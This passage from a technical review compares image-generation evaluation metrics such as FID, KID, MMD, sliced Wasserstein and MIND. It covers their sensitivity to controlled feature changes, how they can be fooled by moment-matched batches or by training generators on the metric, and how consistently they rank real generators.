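Radzikowski and Modrzejewski expressed each change in standard deviations of the noise between sets of real images. On CIFAR-10, the shift moved KID by 24.8 standard deviations and the shrinkage moved it by 1.1. With the Gaussian kernel and the median rule, the changes were 28.8 and 20.3. So the gap in KID scores looks closer to a factor of twenty than 570, though this ratio is very uncertain because 1.1 standard deviations is so close to zero.

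Larger samples help some kernels much more than others. For the rotation, matched exactly to the shift in a separate set of runs, the counts were:

| Images per set | KID's cubic kernel | Gaussian, median rule | Gaussian, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 2,500 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10,000 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
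| 20,000 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

KID's true value is above zero for a rotation because the second moments differ, so KID would detect the rotation with enough images. Five runs at 20,000 images are too few to tell whether the number needed is close to 20,000.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also tried MMDAgg, a test that combines many kernels and bandwidths and corrects for having tried so many. It detected the rotation in every run on CIFAR-10, at every sample size they tried up to 10,000 images. At 10,000 images it took 24 minutes, about 16 times as long as the minute and a half a single kernel took.

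A change that is large in transport distance may not look large to a person, and Radzikowski and Modrzejewski did not test how people would judge these changes. But a 10% loss of spread in the features is a loss of variety, which is one of the things these scores are supposed to measure.

### Eight kinds of change, from mild to severe

Chen's experiments cover more kinds of change and test whether a distance ranks changes by severity as well as whether it detects them. Chen took Inception features of CIFAR-10, reduced them to their 128 most important directions, and drew sets of 200 images. For each kind of change, Chen made versions of increasing severity, then compared a mild version with the most severe one 100 times. A distance gets a pair right if it scores the severe version at least as high as the mild one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

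| Change to the features | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along the main direction | 98% | 100% |
| Shrinkage towards the mean | 27% | 64% |
| New linear correlations | 100% | 100% |
| New nonlinear dependence | 45% | 61% |
| Skew | 50% | 61% |
| Heavier or lighter tails | 52% | 48% |
| Two peaks, same mean and covariance | 55% | 59% |
| Noise in directions where real images hardly vary | 100% | 100% |

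FID and KID are both nearly perfect on the shift, the linear correlations and the added noise. KID does well on correlations, despite its result in the rotation experiment, because a change in correlation can stretch the cloud along a single direction, which KID weights more heavily than an even shrinkage. The extra factor of d is also much smaller with 128 features than with 2,048.

The 27% for shrinkage means that FID usually gave the better score to the more severely collapsed set. This happens because the sampling error falls, and the effect is much stronger here because 200 images are very few for estimating a covariance matrix in 128 dimensions.

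For nonlinear dependence, skew, tails and the two peaks, Chen adjusted the changed features so that their mean and covariance matched the originals. The true FID is then zero at every level of severity, so we should expect results near 50%. KID also compares third moments, which include skew, but it got only 61% of the skewed pairs right. With so few images, KID's sensitivity to skew adds very little. This agrees with the earlier estimate that the cubic term is tiny for Inception features.

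MIND ordered 84% of the pairs correctly on average, compared with 66% for FID and 74% for KID. Even if it got every pair right on the three easy changes, it must have averaged at least 74% on the other five, where FID averaged 46% and KID 59%. On at least one kind of change, though, it got only 51% right, about what guessing would give. An MMD that sums Gaussian kernels of several bandwidths averaged 88%, so the advantage here belongs to distances that respond to more than a few moments, whether or not they are Wasserstein distances.

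A separate experiment by Chen measured detection on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 categories. It again used 200 images per set and 128 directions. The table gives the share of 300 trials in which a permutation test found the change:

| Change | Collection | FID | KID | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% shrinkage | CIFAR-10 | 8% | 6% | 18% |
| 5% shrinkage | Tiny-ImageNet | 8% | 5% | 18% |
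| Added noise, 25% of each feature's spread | CIFAR-10 | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Added noise, 25% of each feature's spread | Tiny-ImageNet | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Shift along the main direction | CIFAR-10 | 67% | 97% | 93% |
| Shift along the main direction | Tiny-ImageNet | 54% | 93% | 88% |
| 2 of 10 classes missing | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 88% | 83% |
| 100 of 200 classes missing | Tiny-ImageNet | 94% | 82% | 65% |

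Chance alone gives about 5%. Chen did not make the changes equal in transport distance, so the rows can't be ranked by difficulty, but the columns can be compared within a row. All three distances usually detected the shift and the missing classes but mostly failed to detect the shrinkage and the added noise. A Wasserstein distance may therefore miss a small loss of spread in 200 images, even though the true distance would include it.

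FID detected fewer shifts than KID and MIND, even though its formula includes the full squared distance between the means. Noise in its covariance term hides the difference. Berthet and colleagues tried a version of FID that keeps only the distance between the means, and it needed far fewer images than FID. When the means differ, KID is close to a rescaled copy of that version, which is probably why it detects shifts so well.

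### Missing classes and collapsed clusters

The missing classes in Chen's table are the most encouraging case of agreement, because generators commonly fail to produce certain subjects. But the agreement seems to depend on how far the absence of those images shifts the mean.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested this by grouping the images into ten clusters and deleting half of the largest one. This moves the mean, and tests with the standard kernels detected the loss. When they shifted the remaining points to restore the original mean, KID's kernel detected the loss in at most 3 of 50 runs, and the Gaussian kernel with the median rule in at most 4 of 50. The Fréchet distance did a little better, detecting it in 1 to 9 of 20 runs, depending on the features. In another test, they instead deleted half of the cluster whose loss would move the mean least. Here the distances agreed because both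 kinds usually missed the loss. No kernel test detected it in more than 7 of 50 runs, and the Fréchet distance detected it in at most 4 of 20.

KID often misses a loss of variety within each class that the Fréchet distance detects. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski pulled every point towards the centre of its own cluster, which keeps the overall mean the same. The Fréchet distance detected this in every run and the Gaussian kernel in nearly every run. KID's kernel detected a 10% pull in at most 2 of 20 runs, and a 25% pull in 7 to 25 of 50 runs. A generator that produces every class but only a few versions of each could therefore get a poor FID and a good KID.

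Much earlier experiments had made the two families look more alike. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, tested several distances on faces and bedrooms, with 2,000 images per set and features from ResNet-34, a network trained on ImageNet. They made three kinds of flawed set:

- For poor realism, they replaced a growing share of the real images with the output of an early GAN.
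- For collapse, they grouped the images into 50 clusters and replaced the images in more and more of the clusters with the cluster's centre.
- For missing subjects, they removed whole clusters and filled the gaps with images from the remaining ones.

The exact Wasserstein distance, FID and the MMD all rose as each flaw got worse. When Xu and colleagues compared raw pixels instead, the Wasserstein distance hardly changed as they added generated images, and it was smaller between the real images and a collapsed set than between two sets of real images. Stanczuk and colleagues later also found smaller distances for averaged faces than for real ones.

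The MMD and FID distinguished generated images from real ones with relatively few samples, but the Wasserstein distance could not do so with fewer than 1,000. Xu and colleagues called FID a good metric for GANs, but they recommended the MMD for practical use, along with a test based on each image's nearest neighbour.

These results are weaker evidence about KID than they seem. Xu and colleagues describe the kernel as typically Gaussian, and a Gaussian kernel responds to changes in total variance that KID's kernel mostly misses. They also tested an extreme form of collapse, in which every image in an affected cluster became identical. And a curve that rises with each flaw doesn't show how a distance weighs one flaw against another, which determines how it ranks two generators with different flaws.

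FID can also be misleading about class differences in small samples. In the practical guide cited earlier, Bischoff, Darcher and their co-workers compared sets of ImageNet photographs of dogs with sets of photographs of other things. The sliced Wasserstein distance and the MMD were larger between dogs and other subjects than between two sets of the same kind, but FID was larger between two sets of non-dog photographs than between dogs and non-dogs. The likely cause is again sampling error, which is larger for a more varied set. In another test, the same group generated images from only some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. All the distances were larger than for randomly chosen images until the sets included at least 800 classes.

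### How often do the means and the spread go wrong together?

If real generators had errors only in their means, FID and KID would almost always agree. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured how much of the Fréchet distance comes from the means in eight comparisons, seven of music and one of images. Some compared a generator with its training data, and others compared two generators or two settings of one generator. The share ranged from 25% to 74%. In the image comparison, between an early diffusion model and CIFAR-10, it was 28%. The other 72% of that model's FID came from the covariance, which has little weight in KID.

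The Fréchet distance has one part for the difference in means and another for the difference in spread. A regression on real data from fifteen pairs of music collections divided the influence on the kernel distances between these two parts. The spread accounted for about 12% of the variation in the distance with KID's cubic kernel, about 2% with a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth, and 58% to 66% with a narrow Gaussian kernel.

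The same data suggest why the rankings can still agree. Across the fifteen pairs, collections whose means were far apart usually differed a lot in spread too, with a correlation between the two gaps of 0.84 for one feature extractor and 0.86 for another. This makes the two influences hard to separate, so the regression's percentages are imprecise. It also means that KID can follow FID closely while responding to only part of what FID measures, as long as worse generators are worse in both mean and spread. Music collections may not behave like image generators, and the correlation gives no reason to expect agreement on two generators of similar quality when one has the better mean and the other the better spread.

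## Can a batch score well and still look wrong?

So far, the sets of images have come from ordinary generators or from controlled changes to real images. Building a batch just to lower a distance can produce meaningless images with an excellent score. This matters because developers have begun to train generators on the distances themselves.

### Many distributions share a mean and covariance

FID is zero whenever two sets have the same mean and covariance, and so is any other distance computed from these two moments alone.

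Chen proves that for every distribution with any spread, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the original is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with that mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, we can construct one by starting at the mean and tossing a coin for each *principal direction* to decide whether to move one standard deviation forwards or backwards along it. The principal directions are perpendicular axes along which the values are uncorrelated.

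Many different batches can have the same mean and covariance. The feature vectors of 50,000 images contain about 102 million numbers, but their mean and covariance contain only about 2.1 million.

Berthet and colleagues give a simple recipe. Suppose the reference features have mean zero and variances of 9 and 16 along two principal directions. The total variance is 25, and its square root is 5. We place four points, at +5 and −5 along each direction, and weight them by the variances:

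| Points | Weight of each point | Variance along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| +5 and −5 on the first direction | 9/50 | 2 × 9/50 × 25 = 9 |
| +5 and −5 on the second direction | 16/50 | 2 × 16/50 × 25 = 16 |

The weights add up to 1, and opposite points cancel, so the mean is zero. Every point lies on an axis, so the product of its coordinates is zero and the features are uncorrelated. The FID is therefore zero, even though the batch has only four distinct points.

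In general, there are two points along each direction, one on each side of the mean at distance √T, where T is the total variance. If the variance along a direction is λ, each of its two points has weight λ/(2T). Inception features need at most 4,096 points.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

Gradient descent can find images whose features have the right moments, though this is harder than placing points. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, 64 pixels wide, and repeatedly adjusted their pixels to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception features closer to those of a set of real ImageNet photographs. The network stayed fixed. The final images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 that 512 other real photographs scored against the same reference. A repeat with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images.

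Chen also tested the idea without images, using 2,500 feature vectors that had two separate peaks but exactly the same mean and covariance as a real CIFAR-10 sample. The FID of 0.003 comes from these vectors.

| Set compared with the real reference | Size of each set | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet photographs | 512 | 58.6 | 0.00001 |
| Optimised noise images | 512 | 24.7 | −0.00005 |
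| Other CIFAR-10 images | 2,500 | 19.5 | 0.0001 |
| Two-peaked feature vectors | 2,500 | 0.003 | −0.0003 |

KID does not detect either construction, because once the means and covariances match, only its third-moment term remains, and that term is tiny. This holds even though Chen did not try to match the third moments.

The negative values come from KID's unbiased formula, which subtracts the difference expected by chance between two independent samples. The two-peaked batch copies the reference sample's own mean and covariance, so almost none of that difference is present, but the formula still subtracts it. For the feature sizes measured on CIFAR-10, this correction is about 0.0003, which accounts for the whole score.

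Part of the noise's advantage comes from scoring it against the same photographs that Chen used to optimise it. A batch that copied the moments of those photographs perfectly would have the same FID against a fresh set as the photographs themselves do, so the noise would tie with real images instead of beating them, which would still be a failure of the metric.

Chen also drew samples from a two-peaked distribution whose true mean and covariance matched those of the real features. The FID was 24.5 with 2,000 vectors per set and 2.00 with 25,000, almost the same as between two real sets of those sizes. Using more data therefore does not make the difference detectable with FID.

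Changing the network does not remove the problem either. Chen fitted a Gaussian to a sample of real features and drew 2,500 vectors from it. With features from DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, the Fréchet distance to the real sample was 33.9 for these vectors and 76.5 for other real images. The distance for other real images includes the sampling error of both sets, but the distance for the Gaussian vectors includes only the error from drawing those vectors, so it is about half as large.

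### An attack on several distances at once

Berthet and colleagues used their method to attack real images. They made 4,096 copies of one image, assigned each copy one of the target points, and adjusted its pixels until its Inception features came close to that point. The changes are invisible unless magnified, so a person would still see 4,096 copies of the same picture.

They then divided each distance after the attack by its value before. A lower percentage means that the attack fooled the distance more:

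| Distance on Inception features | Share left after the attack |
|---|---|
| Squared distance between the means only | 2.6% |
| Sliced FID | 4.2% |
| FID | 11.2% |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 12.2% |
| MIND | 31.1% |

The percentages are relative to the score of identical copies, which is very poor. If the copies' FID were 300, for example, 11.2% of it would still be 34, too high for a strong generator. The attack also didn't bring every copy exactly to its target, or FID would have fallen to zero.

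MIND held up best, but it still lost more than two thirds of its value on a batch that had gained no visible variety. Its advantage comes from comparing the whole sorted list on each line instead of the mean and variance. Slicing does not explain it, since the sliced FID also uses random lines and kept only 4.2% of its value. MIND and the sliced FID did about equally well in the earlier test of ordering training checkpoints, so the extra information matters much more against an attack than for following a model through training.

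MIND probably fell so far partly because the target points look ordinary along a random line. In 2,048 dimensions, their positions on such a line roughly follow a bell curve with the correct variance, and averages over many real features tend to look similar.

The result for the Gaussian kernel shows that even a distance that is zero only for identical distributions can be easy to fool. The attack corrects the means and the total variance, which matter most to a wide kernel. Berthet and colleagues did not test KID's cubic kernel. They also aimed the attack at means and covariances, so it doesn't show how easily images optimised against MIND could fool it.

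### Training a generator on the Fréchet distance

The formula for FID is differentiable, so a generator can in principle learn by reducing it. The obstacle is that a reliable FID takes tens of thousands of images, while a training step can usually process only about a thousand. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found a way around this:

1. The generator produces 1,024 images, and the network computes their feature vectors.
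2. The program updates running averages of the features and of their products. Each new average is 99.9% the old average and 0.1% the average of the new batch.
3. It computes the Fréchet distance between these running moments and the stored moments of the real images.
4. It adjusts the generator to reduce the distance, treating the old part of the averages as fixed.

The real images enter the training only through their mean and covariance. Yang and colleagues used this to continue training finished generators. When they computed the distance from each batch alone, instead of using running averages, FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

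They also measured the Fréchet distance using six networks. To make the results comparable, they divided each distance by the distance for 50,000 real validation photographs, so a ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as those photographs are. Each row of the table starts from the same small generator, pMF-B, which makes an image in a single step. SigLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and MAE is trained to fill in missing parts of images.

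| Networks used in the training distance | FID | Ratio on DINOv2 | Ratio on CLIP | Average ratio, six networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| Inception, SigLIP and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

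Training on Inception features cut FID to less than half the value for real photographs. Distances measured with the other networks improved much less, and with CLIP the images remained 21 times as far from the training set as real ones. Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID but gave a far better average across the networks. Yang and colleagues found that the model with the lowest FID did not make the best pictures, and that models trained on the newer networks produced objects with better structure.

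For another generator, JiT-B, training on Inception lowered FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsened the six-network average from 15.65 to 22.48. The training also reduced the number of times JiT-B runs its network from 200 per image to one. That change could explain some of the damage but not all of it, because training the same model on three networks, also to run once per image, lowered the average to 5.53.

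The mismatch between scores and appearance can be much larger. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The model reached an FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and the six-network average rose to 50.66.

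Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this effect *Fréchet hacking*. They froze pMF-B and learned one fixed noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet it reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In a separate run training JiT-B on Inception, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between 50,000 and 75,000 steps while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Someone tracking only FID would have counted those steps as progress.

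### Would a better network or a different distance help?

A stronger network reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on DINOv2 features alone and scored it with a sliced Wasserstein distance on those features, again divided by the value for real photographs. The ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.01, so by this measure the images were about as close to the training set as real ones. Some pictures, such as one of a lizard, became hard to tell from photographs, but a typewriter still had implausibly arranged keys.

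The choice of distance affects which score improves. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares three training distances on the same networks, for a generator called VAR-d16:

| Training distance | FID | Average Fréchet ratio, six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 3.14 | 6.08 |
| MMD with KID's cubic kernel | 5.95 | 7.41 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 5.63 | 5.71 |

Training on the Fréchet distance gave the best FID, but training on the Gaussian kernel gave the best average. KID's kernel did worst on both, which fits the small weight it gives to errors in spread. On a second generator, the Fréchet distance again gave the best FID, and the Gaussian kernel gave a slightly better average, 12.16 against 12.30.

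A model does not always score best on the distance it was trained on. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one generator on different distances for 100 steps, all on DINOv2 features. The copy trained on the sliced Wasserstein distance scored worse on that distance than the copies trained on a Gaussian-kernel MMD or on the Fréchet distance. Feng and colleagues conclude that the sliced distance works well for evaluation but gives a weak training signal, partly because it compares each generated batch with a limited sample of real images instead of the whole training set.

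### Do people agree with the scores?

Yang and colleagues asked 17 people to compare pairs of image grids, each with nine pictures of the same ImageNet category, and collected 2,929 votes. People preferred the further-trained models to the originals in all three generator families. They still preferred real photographs to the best of these models, pMF-H, although pMF-H had a better FID (0.77, compared with 1.68 for real photographs).

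The models in this study were all trained on Inception, SigLIP and MAE together. The votes therefore show that training on several networks can improve pictures, but they don't test models trained on Inception alone. The evidence of a mismatch for those models comes from the other networks and from visible flaws in their pictures.

### Comparing published scores

A low FID now means different things in different papers. Yang and colleagues evaluated many released models with the same code. Their pMF-H model, trained with a Fréchet loss on Inception features alone, had an FID of 0.72, while RAE-XL, an image generator trained without a Fréchet loss, had 1.16. The order reversed in the averages over six networks, where pMF-H had 4.86 and RAE-XL had 3.26.

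Scores this low are also hard to compare with each other. Chen and colleagues measured an average bias of 0.63 for ImageNet models at 50,000 images, so most of an FID of 0.72 may be sampling error. The difference between 0.72 and 0.77 is about as large as the random variation between two batches.

Training on the evaluation score is spreading to other parts of image generation. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) applies a Fréchet loss to the decoder, the part of some generators that turns a compressed code into pixels. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) leaves the generator unchanged and uses reinforcement learning, rewarding each image by how much it would lower FID. Readers therefore need to know whether any part of a system was trained on the score the paper reports.

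One safeguard is to test on networks not used in training. The six-network average is only a partial check for models trained on Inception, SigLIP and MAE, because those are three of its six networks. For JiT-B trained this way, Gao, Zhou and colleagues report an average of 5.53 over all six networks but 8.45 over the three not used in training. They reduced the second figure to 6.03 by adding a network that, like a GAN's discriminator, keeps learning to separate real from generated images while the generator trains.

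Feng and colleagues train with a Gaussian-kernel MMD on ten networks and evaluate with a sliced Wasserstein distance on those ten and four more. Their final model scored 1.30 on all fourteen and 1.54 on the four not used in training, compared with 1 for real photographs.

Changing only the distance is a much weaker check. A generator that has learned to match the mean and covariance of Inception features should also have a KID close to zero on those features. It would then score very well on both FID and KID, even if its pictures have obvious flaws.

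## When have the distances ranked real generators the same way?

A controlled change gives an image set one error at a time, but real generators usually have several at once. A weak model tends to get both the average and the spread of its features wrong, and then FID, KID and the sliced distances should rank models similarly. Several papers publish two or more of these distances for the same images. We ranked the models by each published distance and calculated the rank correlations and counts of reversed pairs below.

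### Nine generators, one network

The fullest comparison on shared features is by Bischoff and colleagues, who scored nine generators against the ImageNet test images, using Inception features and images 64 pixels wide throughout. Two of the models, GENIE (a diffusion model) and a consistency model (a type trained to make an image in very few steps), were trained directly on 64-pixel ImageNet images. The images from the other seven came from a public collection and were shrunk to that width. Of these seven, BigGAN and ADM are ImageNet generators, and the other five generate images from text, in this case "photo of" and the name of an ImageNet category.

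Each score in the table is an average over three random subsets of 40,000 images. The three MMD columns differ only in the kernel, and the Gaussian kernel has a bandwidth of 64.

| Generator | FID | Sliced Wasserstein (×100) | MMD, Gaussian (×100,000) | MMD, linear | MMD, polynomial (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 5.1 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 11 |
| Consistency model | 5.3 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 0.23 | 16 |
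| VQDM | 9.8 | 4.0 | 15 | 0.52 | 22 |
| Midjourney | 10 | 4.5 | 17 | 0.61 | 29 |
| Wukong | 11 | 4.8 | 19 | 0.62 | 37 |
| Glide | 11 | 4.9 | 18 | 0.62 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12 | 5.0 | 19 | 0.64 | 31 |
| ADM | 11 | 5.1 | 19 | 0.63 | 34 |
| BigGAN | 12 | 5.3 | 19 | 0.63 | 31 |

All five distances rank GENIE and the consistency model in the top two, VQDM third and Midjourney fourth. GENIE is first by FID and the polynomial kernel, and the consistency model is first by the other three. The order of the last five also differs between distances.

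When tied scores get the average of their ranks, the rank correlation is 0.92 between FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, and 0.72 between the sliced Wasserstein distance and the polynomial MMD. Both correlations are this high partly because every distance puts the same two models far ahead of the rest. Among the other seven models, the correlations are 0.86 and 0.43.

Most of the disagreement is among models that nearly tie. Five models have an FID of 11 or 12 and sliced distances within about 10% of each other, so their order partly depends on rounding. The polynomial kernel's disagreements are an exception because they involve larger gaps. Wukong has the worst polynomial score of the nine models, 19% higher than BigGAN's, but its sliced distance is 9% lower than BigGAN's.

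The polynomial column is almost certainly not KID, though it looks similar. KID's kernel divides x·y by the number of features, which gives scores well below 1 on Inception features, and these scores are above 10,000. Without the division, the kernel is (x·y + 1)³, and its cubic term outweighs the others. The linear column is the squared distance between the two means, which is 0.25 for GENIE. That difference would add only 0.75 to GENIE's polynomial score of 11,000, so the polynomial column mostly compares higher moments, whereas KID on Inception features responds mostly to the means. The correlation of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence of how well KID agrees with a Wasserstein distance.

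Multiplying the linear column by 3/2,048 gives the part of KID that comes from the means, which is 0.00037 for GENIE and 0.00034 for the consistency model. A true KID would therefore probably have ranked the consistency model first, unless the difference in second moments outweighed this small gap.

The split at the top is explained better by how much weight each distance gives to the means than by what each distance can detect. The consistency model has the smaller gap in means, and GENIE must have the smaller error in spread, since its FID is lower. Bischoff and colleagues explain the split by what each distance can detect, with GENIE winning on distances that compare a few moments and the consistency model winning on distances that are zero only for identical distributions. But the consistency model also wins with the linear kernel, which compares only the means and so detects the least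 of any distance in the table.

The Gaussian kernel's result fits this explanation. Its bandwidth is wide enough that the score is close to the earlier approximation, the squared distance between the means divided by σ². For GENIE, the approximation is 0.25/4,096, or 0.000061, and the reported score is 0.000070. The approximation is between 80% and 90% of the reported score for all nine generators, so the Gaussian MMD was in effect a distance between means in this comparison.

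FID still ranks the generators in almost the same order as the linear kernel, with a correlation of 0.95, even though the means contribute only about 5% of FID. The two orders stay close because that share is nearly constant, between 4% and 6% for all nine generators.

Bischoff and colleagues also tried a *classifier two-sample test*, which trains a classifier to distinguish generated images from real ones and reports its accuracy. The accuracy is 50% if the two sets are indistinguishable. The test did not settle which generator was best, because a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 69% on the consistency model and 70% on GENIE, while a neural network reached 77% and 72%. The neural network distinguished Midjourney's images from real ones most accurately, at 95%, although Midjourney was fourth by every distance in the table.

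A low score in this experiment means a generator's images resemble ImageNet, not that people would like them. Each model's score also comes from only one set of images. The consistency model's set contained 50,000 images, so two subsets of 40,000 typically share about 32,000, and averaging over three such subsets removes little sampling noise.

### Two generators of chest X-rays

Bischoff and colleagues compared real chest X-rays with images from two generators, a progressively grown GAN and a version of Stable Diffusion. They represented each image by 512 features from CheXzero, a version of CLIP adapted to chest X-rays, and computed each distance on ten random subsets.

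The GAN's images were closer to the real X-rays than Stable Diffusion's were by FID, the sliced Wasserstein distance and a Gaussian-kernel MMD. The Stable Diffusion images were sharper than real X-rays, and the lettering that hospitals print at the top of an X-ray was unrealistic in them. These differences are large and affect many images, so we would expect the distances to agree. Their agreement here is weak evidence that they rank generators the same way in general, because two generators have only two possible orders.

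### Skin lesions: a sweep of training time and guidance

Developers often use these distances to choose between versions of one model. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh did this in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) for a diffusion model trained on 8,012 magnified photographs of skin lesions. They saved the model at four points in training and generated images at four strengths of guidance, which gave 16 versions with 17,217 images each.

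They computed FID on Inception features, and FID, KID and a sliced Wasserstein distance on DINOv2 features. The sixteen versions form 120 pairs, and the table shows how many of these pairs two scores rank in opposite order.

| Scores compared | Pairs in opposite order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FID and KID, both on DINOv2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| KID and sliced Wasserstein, both on DINOv2 | 4 | 0.98 |
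| FID and sliced Wasserstein, both on DINOv2 | 5 | 0.98 |
| FID on Inception and FID on DINOv2 | 11 | 0.94 |

Changing the feature network reversed the order of two to four times as many pairs as changing the distance did. The correlations are high partly because quality varies so widely. The earliest saved versions are much worse than the rest by every score, and FID on DINOv2 features ranges from 227 to 1,326.

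Choosing the guidance strength is a harder test because the candidates are closer together. These are the strengths that gave the lowest score at each point in training, where 1.0 means no guidance:

| Images seen in training | FID, Inception | FID, DINOv2 | KID, DINOv2 | Sliced Wasserstein, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 million | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
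| 15 million | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 25 million | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three DINOv2 distances gave the same best guidance setting at each of the four points. FID on Inception features gave a weaker setting at three of them. A developer tuning guidance on this model would have chosen the same setting with a Wasserstein or a kernel distance on DINOv2 features, but not with Inception features.

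Of the 16 versions, the model at 25 million images with a guidance of 1.5 had the lowest FID and KID on DINOv2. The sliced Wasserstein distance was lowest at 15 million images with the same guidance (0.316 versus 0.319). Kumarasinghe and colleagues averaged over only 128 random directions, so a 1% gap could easily come from the choice of directions.

Their KID includes each image's similarity to itself, which biases it upward. They used 8,012 images from each version, so the bias should be similar across versions and probably changed few rankings.

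### Did the best score give the most useful images?

These images were meant to train a classifier that recognises seven types of lesion, so Kumarasinghe and colleagues could test each distance against a practical result. For each distance, they took the version with the best score, drew 8,012 of its images and trained a classifier on those alone. They repeated the draw 30 times and measured performance on 2,003 real photographs. The measure runs from 0 to 1, averages over the seven types and penalises missed lesions more than false alarms.

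| Training images | Swin-B classifier | ResNet-50 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Best version by FID on Inception | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| Best version by sliced Wasserstein on DINOv2 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| Best version by KID (and FID) on DINOv2 | 0.485 | 0.492 |
| Random draw from all 16 versions | 0.475 | 0.460 |
| Real photographs | 0.542 | 0.571 |

The version with the best KID and the version with the best sliced distance were different but equally useful. Inception features, which often rank generators differently from people, led to the better Swin-B classifier. With ResNet-50, the difference between the FIDs on the two networks was within the noise.

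The advantage also varied by lesion type. With Swin-B, the version with the best Inception FID gave a score of 0.680 on vascular lesions, compared with 0.548 for a random draw. On dermatofibromas, the rarest type, it gave 0.137 against 0.156, which is no measurable improvement. Validation included only 28 photographs of vascular lesions and 23 of dermatofibromas, so individual scores are noisy.

The version with the best Inception FID also produced the images closest to individual training photographs, which is another reason for caution. Their average similarity to the nearest training photograph was 0.884, on a scale where 1 means identical features, compared with 0.836 for a random draw and 0.885 for real photographs that the generator had never seen. On average, the images were no closer to the training set than new photographs are, which is what a good generator should achieve. But a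 distance to the training set can't distinguish this from a mixture of copies and poor images.

### Nine settings with one shared exception

*Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (Seri, Malnick and Avidan, 2026) reports FID and KID for a wider range of subjects. A trained text-to-image model normally starts from pure noise. The paper's method searches a collection for images whose captions resemble the prompt, averages their codes, and shifts the starting noise slightly towards that average.

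They compared this 8-step method with the model's released 50-step sampler and with Reference-Mean Guidance, an earlier 20-step technique that pulls the image towards reference images during most of the process. They tested three models (Scale-RAE, SVG-T2I and SeFi-Image) on three collections (COCO photographs, anime and WikiArt paintings), with 5,000 generated and 5,000 real images in each of the nine settings.

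The new method lowered both FID and KID relative to the released sampler in eight of nine settings. Both rose in the ninth, SeFi-Image on anime, so the choice of distance did not affect the paper's main claim.

Looking at every pair of samplers gives a stricter test. Three samplers make three pairs, so there are 27 pairs over the nine settings. FID and KID order 24 of them the same way. The reversals are:

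| Setting | Samplers | FID | KID (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE, anime | Released / Reference-Mean Guidance | 62.56 / 68.06 | 50.75 / 50.55 |
| SeFi-Image, COCO | Reference-Mean Guidance / retrieval | 31.70 / 31.60 | 7.42 / 7.70 |
| SeFi-Image, anime | Reference-Mean Guidance / retrieval | 70.86 / 69.42 | 54.33 / 55.09 |

In each row, at least one of the distances is nearly tied. In the SeFi-Image rows, both scores differ little between samplers. In the Scale-RAE row, FID rises by 9% while KID stays level.

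Other scores suggest that the rise in FID in the Scale-RAE row reflected worse images. On the same images, the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features more than doubled, from 255 to 626, and CMMD, the kernel distance on CLIP features, rose from 1.03 to 2.29. A measure of how well the pictures match their prompts fell from 0.451 to 0.363. Comparing the two samplers by KID alone would have missed a serious failure. Reference-Mean Guidance probably changed the spread of the features but left the gap in means about the same. On COCO photographs, the same technique made Scale-RAE's pictures less varied for each prompt.

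Because Seri and colleagues computed four distances on the same images, we can also compare the effect of changing the network with that of changing the distance:

| Scores compared | What changes | Pairs in opposite order, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| FID and KID | Distance | 3 |
| FID and FD-DINOv2 | Network | 4 |
| FD-DINOv2 and CMMD | Network and distance | 4 |
| FID and CMMD | Network and distance | 6 |
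| KID and FD-DINOv2 | Network and distance | 7 |
| KID and CMMD | Network and kernel | 7 |

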